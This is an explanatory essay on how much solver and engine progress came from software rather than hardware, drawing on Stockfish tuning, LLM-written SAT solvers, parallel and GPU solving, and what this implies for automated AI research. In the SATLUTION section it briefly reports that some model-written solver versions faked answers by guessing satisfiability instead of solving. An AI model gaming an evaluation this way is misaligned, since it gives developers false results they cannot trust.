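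The gains are about as large as those from small handwritten changes. A tuning of evaluation settings in *Dev Builds » 20220108-0744* (2022) gained about 1.8 rating points over 61,960 short games and 1.6 over 79,408 long ones, judging by wins and losses. A tuning of search settings in *Dev Builds » 20210208-2042* (2021) gained about 0.8 over 117,840 short games. These examples include only successful tunings. In the developer discussion *Double levers*, one participant put the usual gain at 0 to 3 points, while another had only seen SPSA fail. Developers have since applied SPSA to the neural network too. In August 2024, they combined the results of two runs to create a new default network, according to *Dev Builds » 20240820-1859* (2024).

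### SATLUTION's seventy rounds

Tuning a solver's settings can only select among options that a programmer has already written, but language models can change the code itself. AutoSAT, an early system of this kind, lets them change only a few rules inside a simplified CDCL solver. Sun and colleagues report that it beat MiniSat, including tuned versions, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat the much newer Kissat on only 4.

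*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that modifies the code of a whole solver. It started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each round, one language model planned a change and another wrote the code. The system checked the new solver's answers and proofs, then ran it on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, using 800 processor nodes for about an hour. The 70 rounds required at most 28,000 runs, or 4.4 years of processor time at 5,000 seconds each. The changes added more than 10,000 lines of code.

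Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which SATLUTION had not used. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, compared with 334 for that year's winner and 331 for the runner-up on the same machines. The lead is somewhat overstated if the team picked these three after seeing the 2025 results. Yu and colleagues describe the competition winners as human-designed, but the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was developed partly by language models, so the runner-up is the better comparison with human work.

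People still contributed a lot to SATLUTION. The team wrote the testing system and an initial set of rules covering basic SAT techniques, correctness and forbidden shortcuts. In a trial of 20 rounds without these rules, 7 rounds failed and 8 made the solver much worse. Some versions guessed that a formula had a solution instead of finding one. Yu and colleagues could not determine which of the final changes mattered, because the changes were too interdependent for an ablation.

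### A new solver for each family

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had a language model write SAT solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas. They covered 189 families, giving the model 80 percent of each family's formulas and keeping the rest for testing. Each attempt allowed two hours and up to ten evaluations on outside machines. They produced over 5,700 solvers and ran them 1.8 million times. The project took more than 5 years of processor time and cost about $25,000 in language model use.

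For each family, Green and colleagues compared the new solver with whichever of the 2023 to 2026 competition winners had done best on the training formulas. The new solver was better on 121 of the 189 families. Its average score was 12 times better, or 5 times better including the time needed to check its answers. The scores are geometric means of running times, with a formula unsolved after 600 seconds counted as 1,200 seconds, so the ratios depend on the time limit, as similar figures for MIP solvers do.

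Many of the gains come from recognising the problem a formula encodes. One family encodes the placing of rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. CDCL has to refute the formula clause by clause, while the special solver reconstructs the chessboard from the formula and proves the placement impossible because there are more rooks than rows. This works only if the formula has the expected form. In a graph-colouring family, one test formula had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, unlike any in the training set, and the special solver scored 10,000 times worse than the competition winner on the family's test set. Across all families, however, scores on test and training formulas were similar, so such overfitting was not typical.

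Real applications were harder to improve. Green and colleagues put specialized solvers into five existing systems, including software verifiers and a package manager. In two of the five, the new solvers beat the system's own method on new tasks. Some of the other systems already used a SAT solver that reused work between similar formulas, or did not use SAT at all.

Specialised solvers can also help on a mixed benchmark if a program selects among them, as SATzilla does. A solver that combined more than a hundred early versions won the SAT track of the 2026 competition, although satsuma-iter+kissat won overall.

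*Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes CoreForge, a solver that language models built from published papers by repeatedly coding, testing and revising. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026), the language model rewrites the description of the problem without changing the solver, using measured running times as feedback. MIP users do the same by hand when they replace a loose limit with a tighter one, as in the warehouse example.

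### Insight or more computing?

ParamILS, SMAC and SPSA improve software mostly by using computing power. People have to supply the options, but they do not need to understand why one combination works better than another.

The solvers written by language models rely more on existing human insight. Green and colleagues classified the methods in 567 of their solvers and found known algorithms applied to the right problems, not new algorithms. Someone with the same knowledge could have written a rook solver decades ago, but few people would have paid an expert to do it for one family. At an average of $37 per solver, writing one is worthwhile for many more families.

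More testing does not seem to explain the size of these gains. Green and colleagues used about 10 days of processor time per family to run solvers, half of what the 2010 study used to tune one MIP solver for one family. The language model had knowledge of published research that ParamILS lacked, though neither figure includes the computing that trained it. The first solver submitted in each attempt was on average 1.7 times better than the competition winners, and testing helped raise that average to 4.4 by the end. On a logarithmic scale, about 36 percent of the gain came before the outside machines returned any results.

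SAT is unusually suited to this approach because a short test can reveal a tenfold speedup and a separate program can check every answer. For Stockfish, a language model could propose small changes much faster than people do, but confirming each one would take as many games as confirming a person's change.

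## Limits on speedup from parallel hardware

Confirming a small change to Stockfish can take hundreds of thousands of games, but thousands of computers can play them at once because no game depends on another. Tests of SAT and MIP solvers are just as easy to split up, with one problem per core. The search for a single move or the solution of a single problem is much harder to split up, so a user with 64 cores rarely gets an answer 64 times sooner.

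### One core, many cores and GPUs

Until the mid-2000s, processors got faster mainly through higher clock speeds, which sped up existing programs without changes to their code. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, while the 2018 desktop processor that Koch and colleagues used reached at most 4.7 GHz. Higher clock speeds produced too much heat, so manufacturers made each core do more per clock cycle and put more cores on each chip.

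According to Koch and colleagues, higher clock speeds and faster memory help old programs without modification, and new processor instructions help once someone recompiles the programs. Additional cores barely help them until programmers substantially redesign the algorithms.

The factor of 20 for hardware since 2001 therefore applies to one program running on one core of an otherwise idle machine. Keeping the other cores busy roughly halved the program's speed, which suggests that eight copies on the eight cores would do about 80 times the work, rather than 160. GPUs have thousands of simpler cores and can do far more arithmetic, but only for programs that suit them.

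### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that cannot be divided limits its speedup. If a share p of the work divides evenly among n cores and the rest runs on one core, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 95 percent of a program's work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup on 64 cores of 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/64), or about 15. Even unlimited cores could not raise the speedup above 20, because the remaining 5 percent of the work would still take as long as before.

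The formula assumes that the total work stays the same. In a search, cores may repeat one another's work or examine cases that a single core would have skipped. They may also find a shortcut by chance.

### Alpha-beta search and Lazy SMP

Alpha-beta search uses earlier results to skip moves. In the small chess tree with nine positions, the engine scored only five because it had already calculated that move A was worth 3 before it searched B and C. If three cores search A, B and C at the same time, A's value is not yet available to the cores searching B and C, so the three cores score all nine positions. This takes as long as scoring three positions on one core, compared with five in the original search, so three cores give a speedup of 1.67.

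Many parallel engines, including Stockfish before 2016, reduced this waste by searching the first move at a position before dividing the others among the cores. But some moves take much longer to search than others, so cores that finished early often had to wait.

Stockfish 7 replaced this method with Lazy SMP, which barely coordinates the cores. Every thread (a sequence of instructions that can run on its own core) searches the whole position from the start, and the threads share little except the transposition table. Some threads search one level deeper than others, and each keeps its own records for ordering moves, so they soon examine different parts of the tree. When a thread reaches a position that another has finished searching, it can use the result stored in the table. The threads rarely wait for each other, but they duplicate some work.

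In tests by Stockfish's developers with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, eight threads beat one by 179 rating points, while giving one thread eight times as much time gained 218. The developers report the ratio of these gains, 82 percent, as the efficiency of the extra threads.

That is a ratio of rating points, and the ratio of speeds is lower. Eight times the time is three doublings, each worth about 73 points. At that rate, 179 points equal 2.46 doublings, or a speedup of 5.5, which is 69 percent of the ideal. The true speedup is probably lower, since the first doubling usually adds more points than the last.

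Another test limited the number of positions searched instead of the time. To play as well as one thread, 64 threads needed about twice as many positions, so about half of their work was wasted and 64 cores were equivalent to at most 32. The wasted share shrank as the search got longer. The developers extrapolate to the long games of engine championships and suggest an efficiency of 80 percent or more with over 300 threads, though they call this "a leap of faith". In 2025 Stockfish 17.1 removed the engine's limit of 1,024 threads.

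### Choosing playouts before the results arrive

Monte Carlo tree search has a similar problem, because each playout should depend on the results of those before it. Parallel cores have to choose moves while earlier playouts are still running. If they all used the same statistics, they would all choose the same move.

A common remedy is virtual loss, which counts an unfinished playout as a loss until its result arrives. In the earlier example, moves A, B and C had won 9 of 15, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6 playouts, and the selection formula favoured C. With virtual losses, the first of four cores takes C, the next two take A and the fourth takes C again. A program on one core would have chosen C again immediately if the first playout had won. The four cores therefore choose their playouts less well than one core running the same number in sequence.

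Programs with large neural networks have this problem even on a single GPU, because they evaluate positions in batches. A program that makes 1,600 playouts in batches of 64 can update its search with new results only 25 times.

The cores can also grow separate trees and combine the statistics at the end. This avoids waiting, but each core searches without the others' results. Guillaume Chaslot, Mark Winands and Jaap van den Herik compared the methods in 2008 on a 13-by-13 Go board, and separate trees did best in their program.

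### Sharing clauses or splitting the formula

A parallel SAT solver can run a portfolio, in which several solvers, or copies of one solver with different settings, work on the same formula until one finishes. Suppose a solver is equally likely to take 10 or 1,000 seconds on a formula, depending on an early random choice. One run takes 505 seconds on average. With eight independent runs, the chance that all are slow is 1 in 256, so the first to finish takes 14 seconds on average, a 36-fold speedup from eight cores.

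A single core could achieve much of this speedup by switching between the eight runs, which would take about 111 seconds on average, 4.5 times less than one run. That factor of 4.5 comes from software, and the remaining factor of 8 comes from hardware. A simple portfolio would save no time if every run took 1,000 seconds, as may happen when a formula has no solution and every run needs a long proof.

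Portfolio solvers exchange learned clauses so that each solver can use the others' deductions. They share mainly short clauses and those with a low glue score, because every imported clause adds to the work of unit propagation. Dominik Schreiber and Peter Sanders reported in 2021 that their solver Mallob performed better on 640 cores than an improved version of the earlier parallel solver HordeSat did on 2,560. Most of the difference came from better ways of sharing clauses. They later found that most of the benefit of sharing remained even when every thread ran an identical solver.

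Cube-and-conquer instead splits the formula into many cases, called cubes, which CDCL solvers work on independently. To choose the splits, another solver first looks ahead to find variables whose values would simplify the formula most. Fixing 20 variables in every possible way gives about a million cubes.

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method in 2016 to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. It asks whether one can colour all the positive whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same colour. They found that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. They split the problem into about a million cubes, which took a little over two minutes each on average. The proof took about two days on 800 cores, or 4.4 years of processor time, and filled almost 200 terabytes.

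The method works best when the cubes take similar amounts of time, since one very hard cube can leave most of a supercomputer idle. In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher reported speedups proportional to the number of cores, even with thousands of them, on a geometry problem about empty hexagons. They had designed the split for that problem, and a general-purpose solver may not find one as good.

### Small trees and fixed orders in integer programming

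Branch and bound can be divided among cores because each open node is a separate problem, but a solver starts with only the root node. Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Previously Unsolved MIP Instances with ParaSCIP on Supercomputers*, call the period before every core has work the ramp-up. During the ramp-down at the end, too little work remains to keep all the cores busy.

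In integer programming, the root node can take most of the running time. Koch and colleagues found 13 problems that took the best modern solver more than half an hour, and on four of these a solver with one thread was faster than any with eight. The first linear program took most of the time on these problems. Solvers can run several LP methods at once and keep the first answer, but this slows them down if the default method would have finished first.

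Many users also need a deterministic solver, which repeats the same steps whenever it gets the same input. In a parallel solver, small differences in timing can change which node a core receives and therefore the whole search. *Para-B&B* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deterministic parallel version of HiGHS in which each thread has its own copy of the solver's data. The threads explore separate nodes, wait for one another, and then merge their findings in a fixed order. On 80 MIPLIB problems, eight threads were on average 2.17 times as fast as one, and threads were idle 35 percent of the time. By Amdahl's law, this speedup corresponds to a parallel share of 62 percent, which would limit the speedup to a factor of 2.6 for any number of threads.

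In *N2N*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested much larger numbers of cores. Their system, also called N2N, distributes the nodes of an existing solver over many machines, as the older ParaSCIP does for SCIP. The table shows how much faster 1,000 processes were than one thread of the same solver, on a cluster with Huawei's Kunpeng processors and on one with x86 processors.

| System | Kunpeng | x86 |
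|---|---|---|
| ParaSCIP | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| N2N with SCIP | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| N2N with HiGHS | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| ParaSCIP, deterministic | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| N2N with SCIP, deterministic | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| N2N with HiGHS, deterministic | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Deterministic ParaSCIP was slower on 1,000 processes than SCIP on one thread. When runs did not have to be deterministic, N2N with SCIP achieved a 15.6-fold speedup with 100 processes on Kunpeng processors, but using 1,000 processes increased that speedup by less than 50%.

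These results also come from problems that favour parallel solving. For the first three rows, Wang and colleagues chose problems that took SCIP between 1 and 24 hours and at least 1,000 nodes. Only ten problems remained for the deterministic tests, because a deterministic parallel version of SCIP had beaten one thread on 14 of 240. Part of N2N's speedup also comes from software, because N2N tries several kinds of presolve and other search methods that the single-threaded baseline did not use.

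### Better algorithms leave less to divide

HiGHS gained much less from N2N than SCIP did. On one thread of the Kunpeng cluster, HiGHS was about three times as fast as SCIP on nearly the same problems. Its search trees had about a quarter as many nodes, which left less work for the other processes. N2N also had to switch off presolve when HiGHS worked on individual nodes, so smaller trees explain only part of the difference.

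Koch and colleagues found the same effect over two decades of progress. Nearly all the modern methods they list aim to reduce the number of nodes in the search tree. On the problem cap6000, the number fell from 16,768 to one. Many cores could have shared the old tree, but the new one leaves almost nothing to share. Out of 339 problems, the old solvers finished 2 at the root node and the new ones 25. Koch and colleagues conclude that improvements in hardware and algorithms now work against each other to some extent, which was not the case when single cores were getting faster.

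According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021), a small search tree almost guarantees poor scaling. Poor scaling can therefore be a sign of a good solver that needs only a small tree, and a weak solver may show a large speedup because it has more unnecessary work to divide among processors.

### ParaSCIP on 80,000 cores

Supercomputers can still help with the hardest problems. Shinano and colleagues used ParaSCIP to solve 21 previously unsolved MIPLIB problems. One of them, rmine10, took 48 runs over about 75 days and about 5,660 years of processor time. One of those runs used 80,000 cores of the Titan supercomputer, a record for integer programming at the time. After the first run, the best solution was already within 0.15 percent of the bound, so nearly all the computing went into closing that gap.

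Cores were idle less than 2 percent of the time in many of the runs, so dividing the work was not the main difficulty. But even a perfect 80,000-fold speedup allows only about 16 more yes-or-no variables if each one doubles the work. Shinano and colleagues make the same point, and credit their success partly to changes in the algorithm that came with running in parallel. ParaSCIP simplifies the problem again whenever a core receives a new node. It can also start many differently configured searches at the root and continue with the most promising one. These problems were therefore solved faster because of both hardware and software, and the published runs do not separate the two contributions.

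### Linear programming on GPUs

In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used GPUs. Simplex and interior-point methods solve systems of equations at every step by factorising a matrix, which means writing it as a product of simpler ones. In most real problems each constraint involves only a few variables, so the matrix is mostly zeros. Factorising such a matrix involves irregular memory access and many calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, whereas GPUs are best at doing the same calculation on large blocks of data.

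First-order methods avoid factorisation. The best known for linear programming is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), the basis of Google's solver PDLP. PDHG alternates between adjusting the variables and adjusting a weight for each constraint, which rises while the constraint is violated.

Suppose a company must buy at least 3 tonnes of a material at 2 euros per tonne, as cheaply as possible. Let x be the amount and y the price for missing the requirement. With step sizes of 0.5, one step is

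new x = x − 0.5 × (2 − y), or zero if that is negative

new y = y + 0.5 × (3 − (2 × new x − x)), or zero if that is negative

Starting from zero, x stays at 0 for two steps while y rises to 3. Then x increases to 0.5, 1.5, 2.6 and 3.6, overshoots to about 4.3 and turns back. The two values spiral in towards the answer, x = 3 and y = 2.

For a large problem, most of the work in each step is multiplying the constraint matrix by a vector, once for the primal variables and once for the dual variables. A GPU can calculate thousands of entries of the result at once. But the method may need a very large number of steps to reach an accurate solution, so its speed depends heavily on the tolerance, the error at which it may stop.

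PDLP added presolve, better scaling and restarts, among other things. Its original restart rule used a sequential calculation poorly suited to GPUs. The GPU version, cuPDLP, replaced that rule, according to *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026). *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) shows that the method behind cuPDLPx, a newer GPU solver, is a special case of the method behind a rival solver, HPR-LP.

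Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, describe ShardLP, which spreads one linear program over many GPUs. It solved 10 of Google's 11 very large test problems, while PDLP solved 8 on ordinary processors. The largest problem, with 1.185 billion variables, took ShardLP 9.9 minutes on eight GPUs and PDLP 21 hours on 32 processor cores, 128 times as long. For nine of the ten problems, ShardLP used the Google study's accuracy test, which applies to a rescaled version of the problem. For the tenth, it met a tolerance of one part in a million on the original problem. The times exclude input preparation.

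Adding GPUs does not always speed up a solver. On a shipping problem, 4,000 steps took 107 seconds on one GPU and 113 seconds on four, because the time spent exchanging data offset the time saved on arithmetic. A method that skips unnecessary exchanges sped up the computation on another problem by a factor of 1.27 to 1.52.

GPU methods fit less easily into branch and bound. Gomory's cuts need an exact corner of the set of allowed solutions, while PDHG gives an approximate point that is often not a corner. A MIP solver also has to recognise nodes with no solution, and *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) presents a GPU solver that can certify that a linear program has none. The GPU solver cuOpt still trailed commercial integer programming solvers in early 2026.

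### Dividing the credit

Three of Google's test problems have published times for Gurobi and PDLP on CPUs and for ShardLP on GPUs. Comparing these times shows how much of the speedup came from changing the method while still using CPUs.

| Problem | Gurobi | PDLP | ShardLP on GPUs | Gurobi to PDLP | PDLP to ShardLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Match | 32.4 hours | 9.3 hours | 232 seconds | 3.5 times faster | 145 times faster |
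| TSP-Gaia-10M | 28.1 hours | 3.0 hours | 243 seconds | 9.4 times faster | 44 times faster |
| Supply Chain | 2.5 hours | 18.9 hours | 162 seconds | 7.6 times slower | 420 times faster |

The speedup depends heavily on the baseline. On the supply chain problem, ShardLP was 420 times as fast as PDLP but only 56 times as fast as Gurobi, the solver a user would have chosen before ShardLP. On a fourth problem, which PDLP did not solve, ShardLP was 9 times as fast as Gurobi. The last column also includes the effect of software improvements made since the original PDLP, which cannot be separated from the hardware gains because Deza and colleagues did not run ShardLP on ordinary processors.

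The supply chain problem shows that crediting hardware or software alone can be misleading. Suppose Gurobi's methods would gain nothing from a GPU, and treat the whole change from PDLP to ShardLP as hardware. If the method changes first, software makes the solver 7.6 times slower and hardware makes it 420 times faster. If the hardware changes first, it contributes nothing, and software supplies the entire factor of 56. Hardware's share of the total gain on a logarithmic scale therefore ranges from zero to 150 percent, depending on which change comes first. Nearly all of the gain is an interaction like the one in the Time Leap Challenge, because the speedup on this problem requires both a GPU and a method that can use it.

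PDHG and general-purpose GPUs both existed for years before they were combined to solve linear programs. Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock published their analysis of PDHG in 2011, when programmers could already use GPUs for general calculations. The GPU version of PDLP, a solver based on PDHG, followed in 2023, after its developers had added the restarts and scaling that made the method practical for linear programs. Faster GPUs increased the speedup, but much of the delay came from the time it took to find and adapt a suitable method.

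## What solver and engine history implies for machine learning research

New chess engines, Go programs and solvers outperform old ones on the same machine, often by large factors. Some forecasters take this as evidence that AI could improve a great deal without more computers. Their argument has four steps:

1. In several fields, software has contributed about as much progress as hardware.
2. AI software probably responds to research in a similar way.
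3. AI systems will be able to do the work of AI researchers, and a company could run a very large number of them.
4. Every improvement in AI software would then yield more or better automated researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner, even if nobody built another chip.

Forecasters call the resulting acceleration a software intelligence explosion. Christiano proposed the chess experiment to gather evidence about it. In the discussion below *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he reasons that if doubling research effort doubles performance in several unrelated fields, it will probably have a similar effect on neural networks.

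The argument overlooks the computing power used in development. These histories compare finished programs on a fixed machine, but a software intelligence explosion would also have to happen with a fixed supply of computers for development. A commenter in the same discussion gives the example of the Go program KataGo. On one processor core, with a single playout per move, KataGo plays at 5 dan on an online server, a level that older programs could not reach on large computing clusters. This is an enormous software gain when measured at run time, but KataGo needed GPU-years of training to achieve it. These histories support the argument only to the extent that developers could have made the same gains without more development compute.

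### The return to research effort

Economists summarise how software responds to research with a number called r. *Estimating Idea Production* starts from a standard equation in growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the software's efficiency, I is the research input per year and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger effort speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The return to research effort, r, is λ/β. When λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

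Suppose a field has 100 automated researchers and 100 researcher-years of past work, and that doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. The table shows how long each doubling of cumulative research takes if the number of researchers rises only at the end of each doubling.

| r | Efficiency gain per doubling of research | First doubling | Second | Third |
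|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1 year | 1.4 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 times | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months |

With r = 2, the first 100 researcher-years make the software four times as efficient, so 400 researchers do the next 200 researcher-years of work in six months. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

This example assumes that research needs only researchers. If it depends equally on researchers and experiment compute, doubling the researchers with compute fixed multiplies research effort by only √2 (about 1.41). Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. It also shows that if a company spends its budget efficiently,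 an input's share of spending equals its weight in research. If researchers have a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

However, more efficient software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, doubling training efficiency lets them run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the threshold for r returns to 1. But if they have to test ideas in runs as large as the company's biggest, the number of experiments stays the same. Much of the disagreement about software intelligence explosions is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

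### Estimates for Stockfish, SAT and linear programming

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. The last column shows the simplest estimate, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

| Field | Measure of research input | Data on efficiency | r | Uncertainty | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Fishtest tests per day | 255 measurements | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
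| SAT solvers | authors of papers | one overall speedup | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | one overall speedup | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The ranges for SAT and linear programming are 90 percent intervals. They are wide because each field contributes one data point, and even these intervals are valid only if the equation is right.

Stockfish has the best data, although its research input is largely compute. Stockfish's λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests per day raised the rate of progress by only about 31 percent. Erdil and colleagues also note that the causation could run the other way, since people may put more effort into an engine when the work looks promising.

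The high return for SAT solvers rests on weak evidence. Erdil and colleagues assumed that solvers double in speed every two years. This figure combines a conventional doubling time for hardware with the claim by Fichte and colleagues that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. But the Time Leap Challenge counted solved instances, not speedups, and its corrected results support only rough parity. At the rate of improvement that Grace measured between the 2007 and 2009 competitions, solver speed would take about five years to double, which would lower the simple ratio from 4.17 to 1.67.

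Leaving out experiment compute can also inflate r, as Erdil and colleagues acknowledge. Their SAT figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 8 percent a year. If the computing used to test solvers doubled every two years and is weighted equally with the number of authors, research input grew by about 21 percent a year, and the simple ratio falls from 4.17 to 1.6. With the five-year doubling time as well, it falls to about 0.65. Reasonable assumptions can therefore put the return for SAT solvers above or below 1.

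These estimates still influence forecasts. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and colleagues made them, uses a return of 1.25 by default in its economic model GATE. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined past returns to software research in a 2025 report on whether automated AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both groups' estimates are too low for progress to accelerate with a fixed human workforce, so any acceleration would have to come from AI systems adding to the research effort.

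### Why software and hardware gains might be similar in size

Three explanations could account for why software and hardware contributed about equally to progress. Programmers may have had good ideas that owed little to faster computers. They may have had ideas that work only at a larger scale, which faster computers made possible. Or cheaper computing may have let them find more improvements by running more experiments. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

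| Explanation | New software on an old machine | If users' machines stopped improving | If development compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ideas | large gain | progress continues | progress continues |
| Ideas that need scale | small gain | progress slows | progress continues while users' machines improve |
| More experiments | large gain | progress continues | progress slows |

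Ideas that arose independently of hardware progress explain Monte Carlo tree search on small Go boards well, along with much of the revival of Gomory's cuts. They do not explain why software and hardware gains are about equal, but this rough equality could be a coincidence, since estimates of software's share range from about a third to three-quarters, depending on the field, the period and the level of performance.

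The comparison between Fritz and Stockfish 8 fits the second explanation better, because the software gain was only about 50 at the 1995 level of play and far larger at the modern level. The contrast between Knuth's two SAT solvers also fits it better, since only the one that learned clauses gained much from a faster machine. Stockfish's recent progress fits the third explanation, because its developers could not have detected most of the small gains without Fishtest.

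A time-leap experiment can identify ideas that need scale, but it cannot distinguish improvements found through large experiments from those found without them, because both produce a program that runs well on an old machine. Telling them apart requires records of how much computing developers used, which few projects have published. A plausible estimate of the total investment in chess engine research over time, for which Christiano offered a prize, would have helped.

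For language models, scale mostly means the size of the training run. Training uses development compute, so a company with a fixed supply of chips would be unable to make gains that need larger training runs or more experiments.

### Gains that grow with the training run

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the techniques responsible. They trained small language models with different techniques and measured how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well.

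Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type of neural network most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7, so the techniques overlap, much as cutting planes do in integer programming. Even with published estimates for techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold.

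Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, processes a whole passage at once. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at about 77 times for the training budgets of 2017. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model.

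| Change | Estimated gain at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of hardware progress. By these estimates, a developer who had kept the same small training budget would have gained much less from better software than the headline figure.

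Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers without changing their design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the company's training efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs. When compared with a simpler Transformer, the advantage stays at a factor of two, so efficiency doesn't appear to improve.

The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Better training settings for large LSTMs could also narrow their gap with Transformers, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly anyone has tried to train large LSTMs well. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total even if the estimated difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers is 25 percent too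 high or too low.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large training runs but question what would happen if budgets stopped growing. Researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because they expected budgets to grow. If budgets had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed budget. Christiano made a similar point about chess, where few people still write engines for weak computers. This is a good objection to projecting the past onto a world with fixed compute, but it doesn't show that equally good methods exist at a fixed scale.

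The headline rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that relaxing some assumptions could change the estimates by nearly a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that all have efficiency doubling every six to eight months, and argues that they agree by accident. Two of them are for training a model and the third is for running one.

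### How AI experiments differ from solver tests

The two tests of Hirsch's change to Stockfish took 231 days of processor time, but 10,000 cores could finish them in about half an hour. A small language-model experiment of 10^19 operations costs a similar amount or less, and takes about seven hours on a modern GPU, which can sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations would take the same GPU about a year, and the largest runs are far bigger. Adding GPUs shortens a training run less reliably than adding computers shortens a set of chess games, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

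AI companies already use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. As in the Stockfish project, testing and exploration use far more computing than the change that goes into the product. We cannot infer from this how quickly OpenAI would have progressed with less compute, because a company that has the chips will naturally use them.

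AI agents can reduce the human work in each experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers coding agents in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's summary, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs. An agent that detects a failing run early can save some compute, but a successful run still needs as many chips as before.

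The agents also use chips themselves. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the supply of chips were fixed, automated researchers would compete with their own experiments for computing time.

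A clear score makes automated research easier. Chess games have results, and a separate program can check a SAT solver's answers. Language models have no equally good measure of overall quality. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined training methods and public text collections from different years to see which had improved models more. Because each collection contains different text, Patel and Han could not compare models by how well they predicted it, so they used a set of mostly multiple-choice questions. Models trained on a varied collection that included scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did much worse on these questions than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han suspect that the specialised material did not help with the questions. Solver developers agree on what it means to solve a problem, although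 their benchmarks can also mislead, as the range from 37 to 8,125 for one set of integer programs shows.

Small tests are most useful when their results carry over to full-sized programs. Stockfish's short games usually predict its long games well enough to filter out bad changes, and results on small Hex boards predicted those on larger ones. In language modelling, an influential 2020 rule for balancing model size and training data turned out to be wrong for large models. Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced the error partly to the small models used in the original tests. They also warn that a method could do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale, so a researcher who ran only small tests would reject it. KataGo's developer saw a mild version of this with techniques that helped only later in training.

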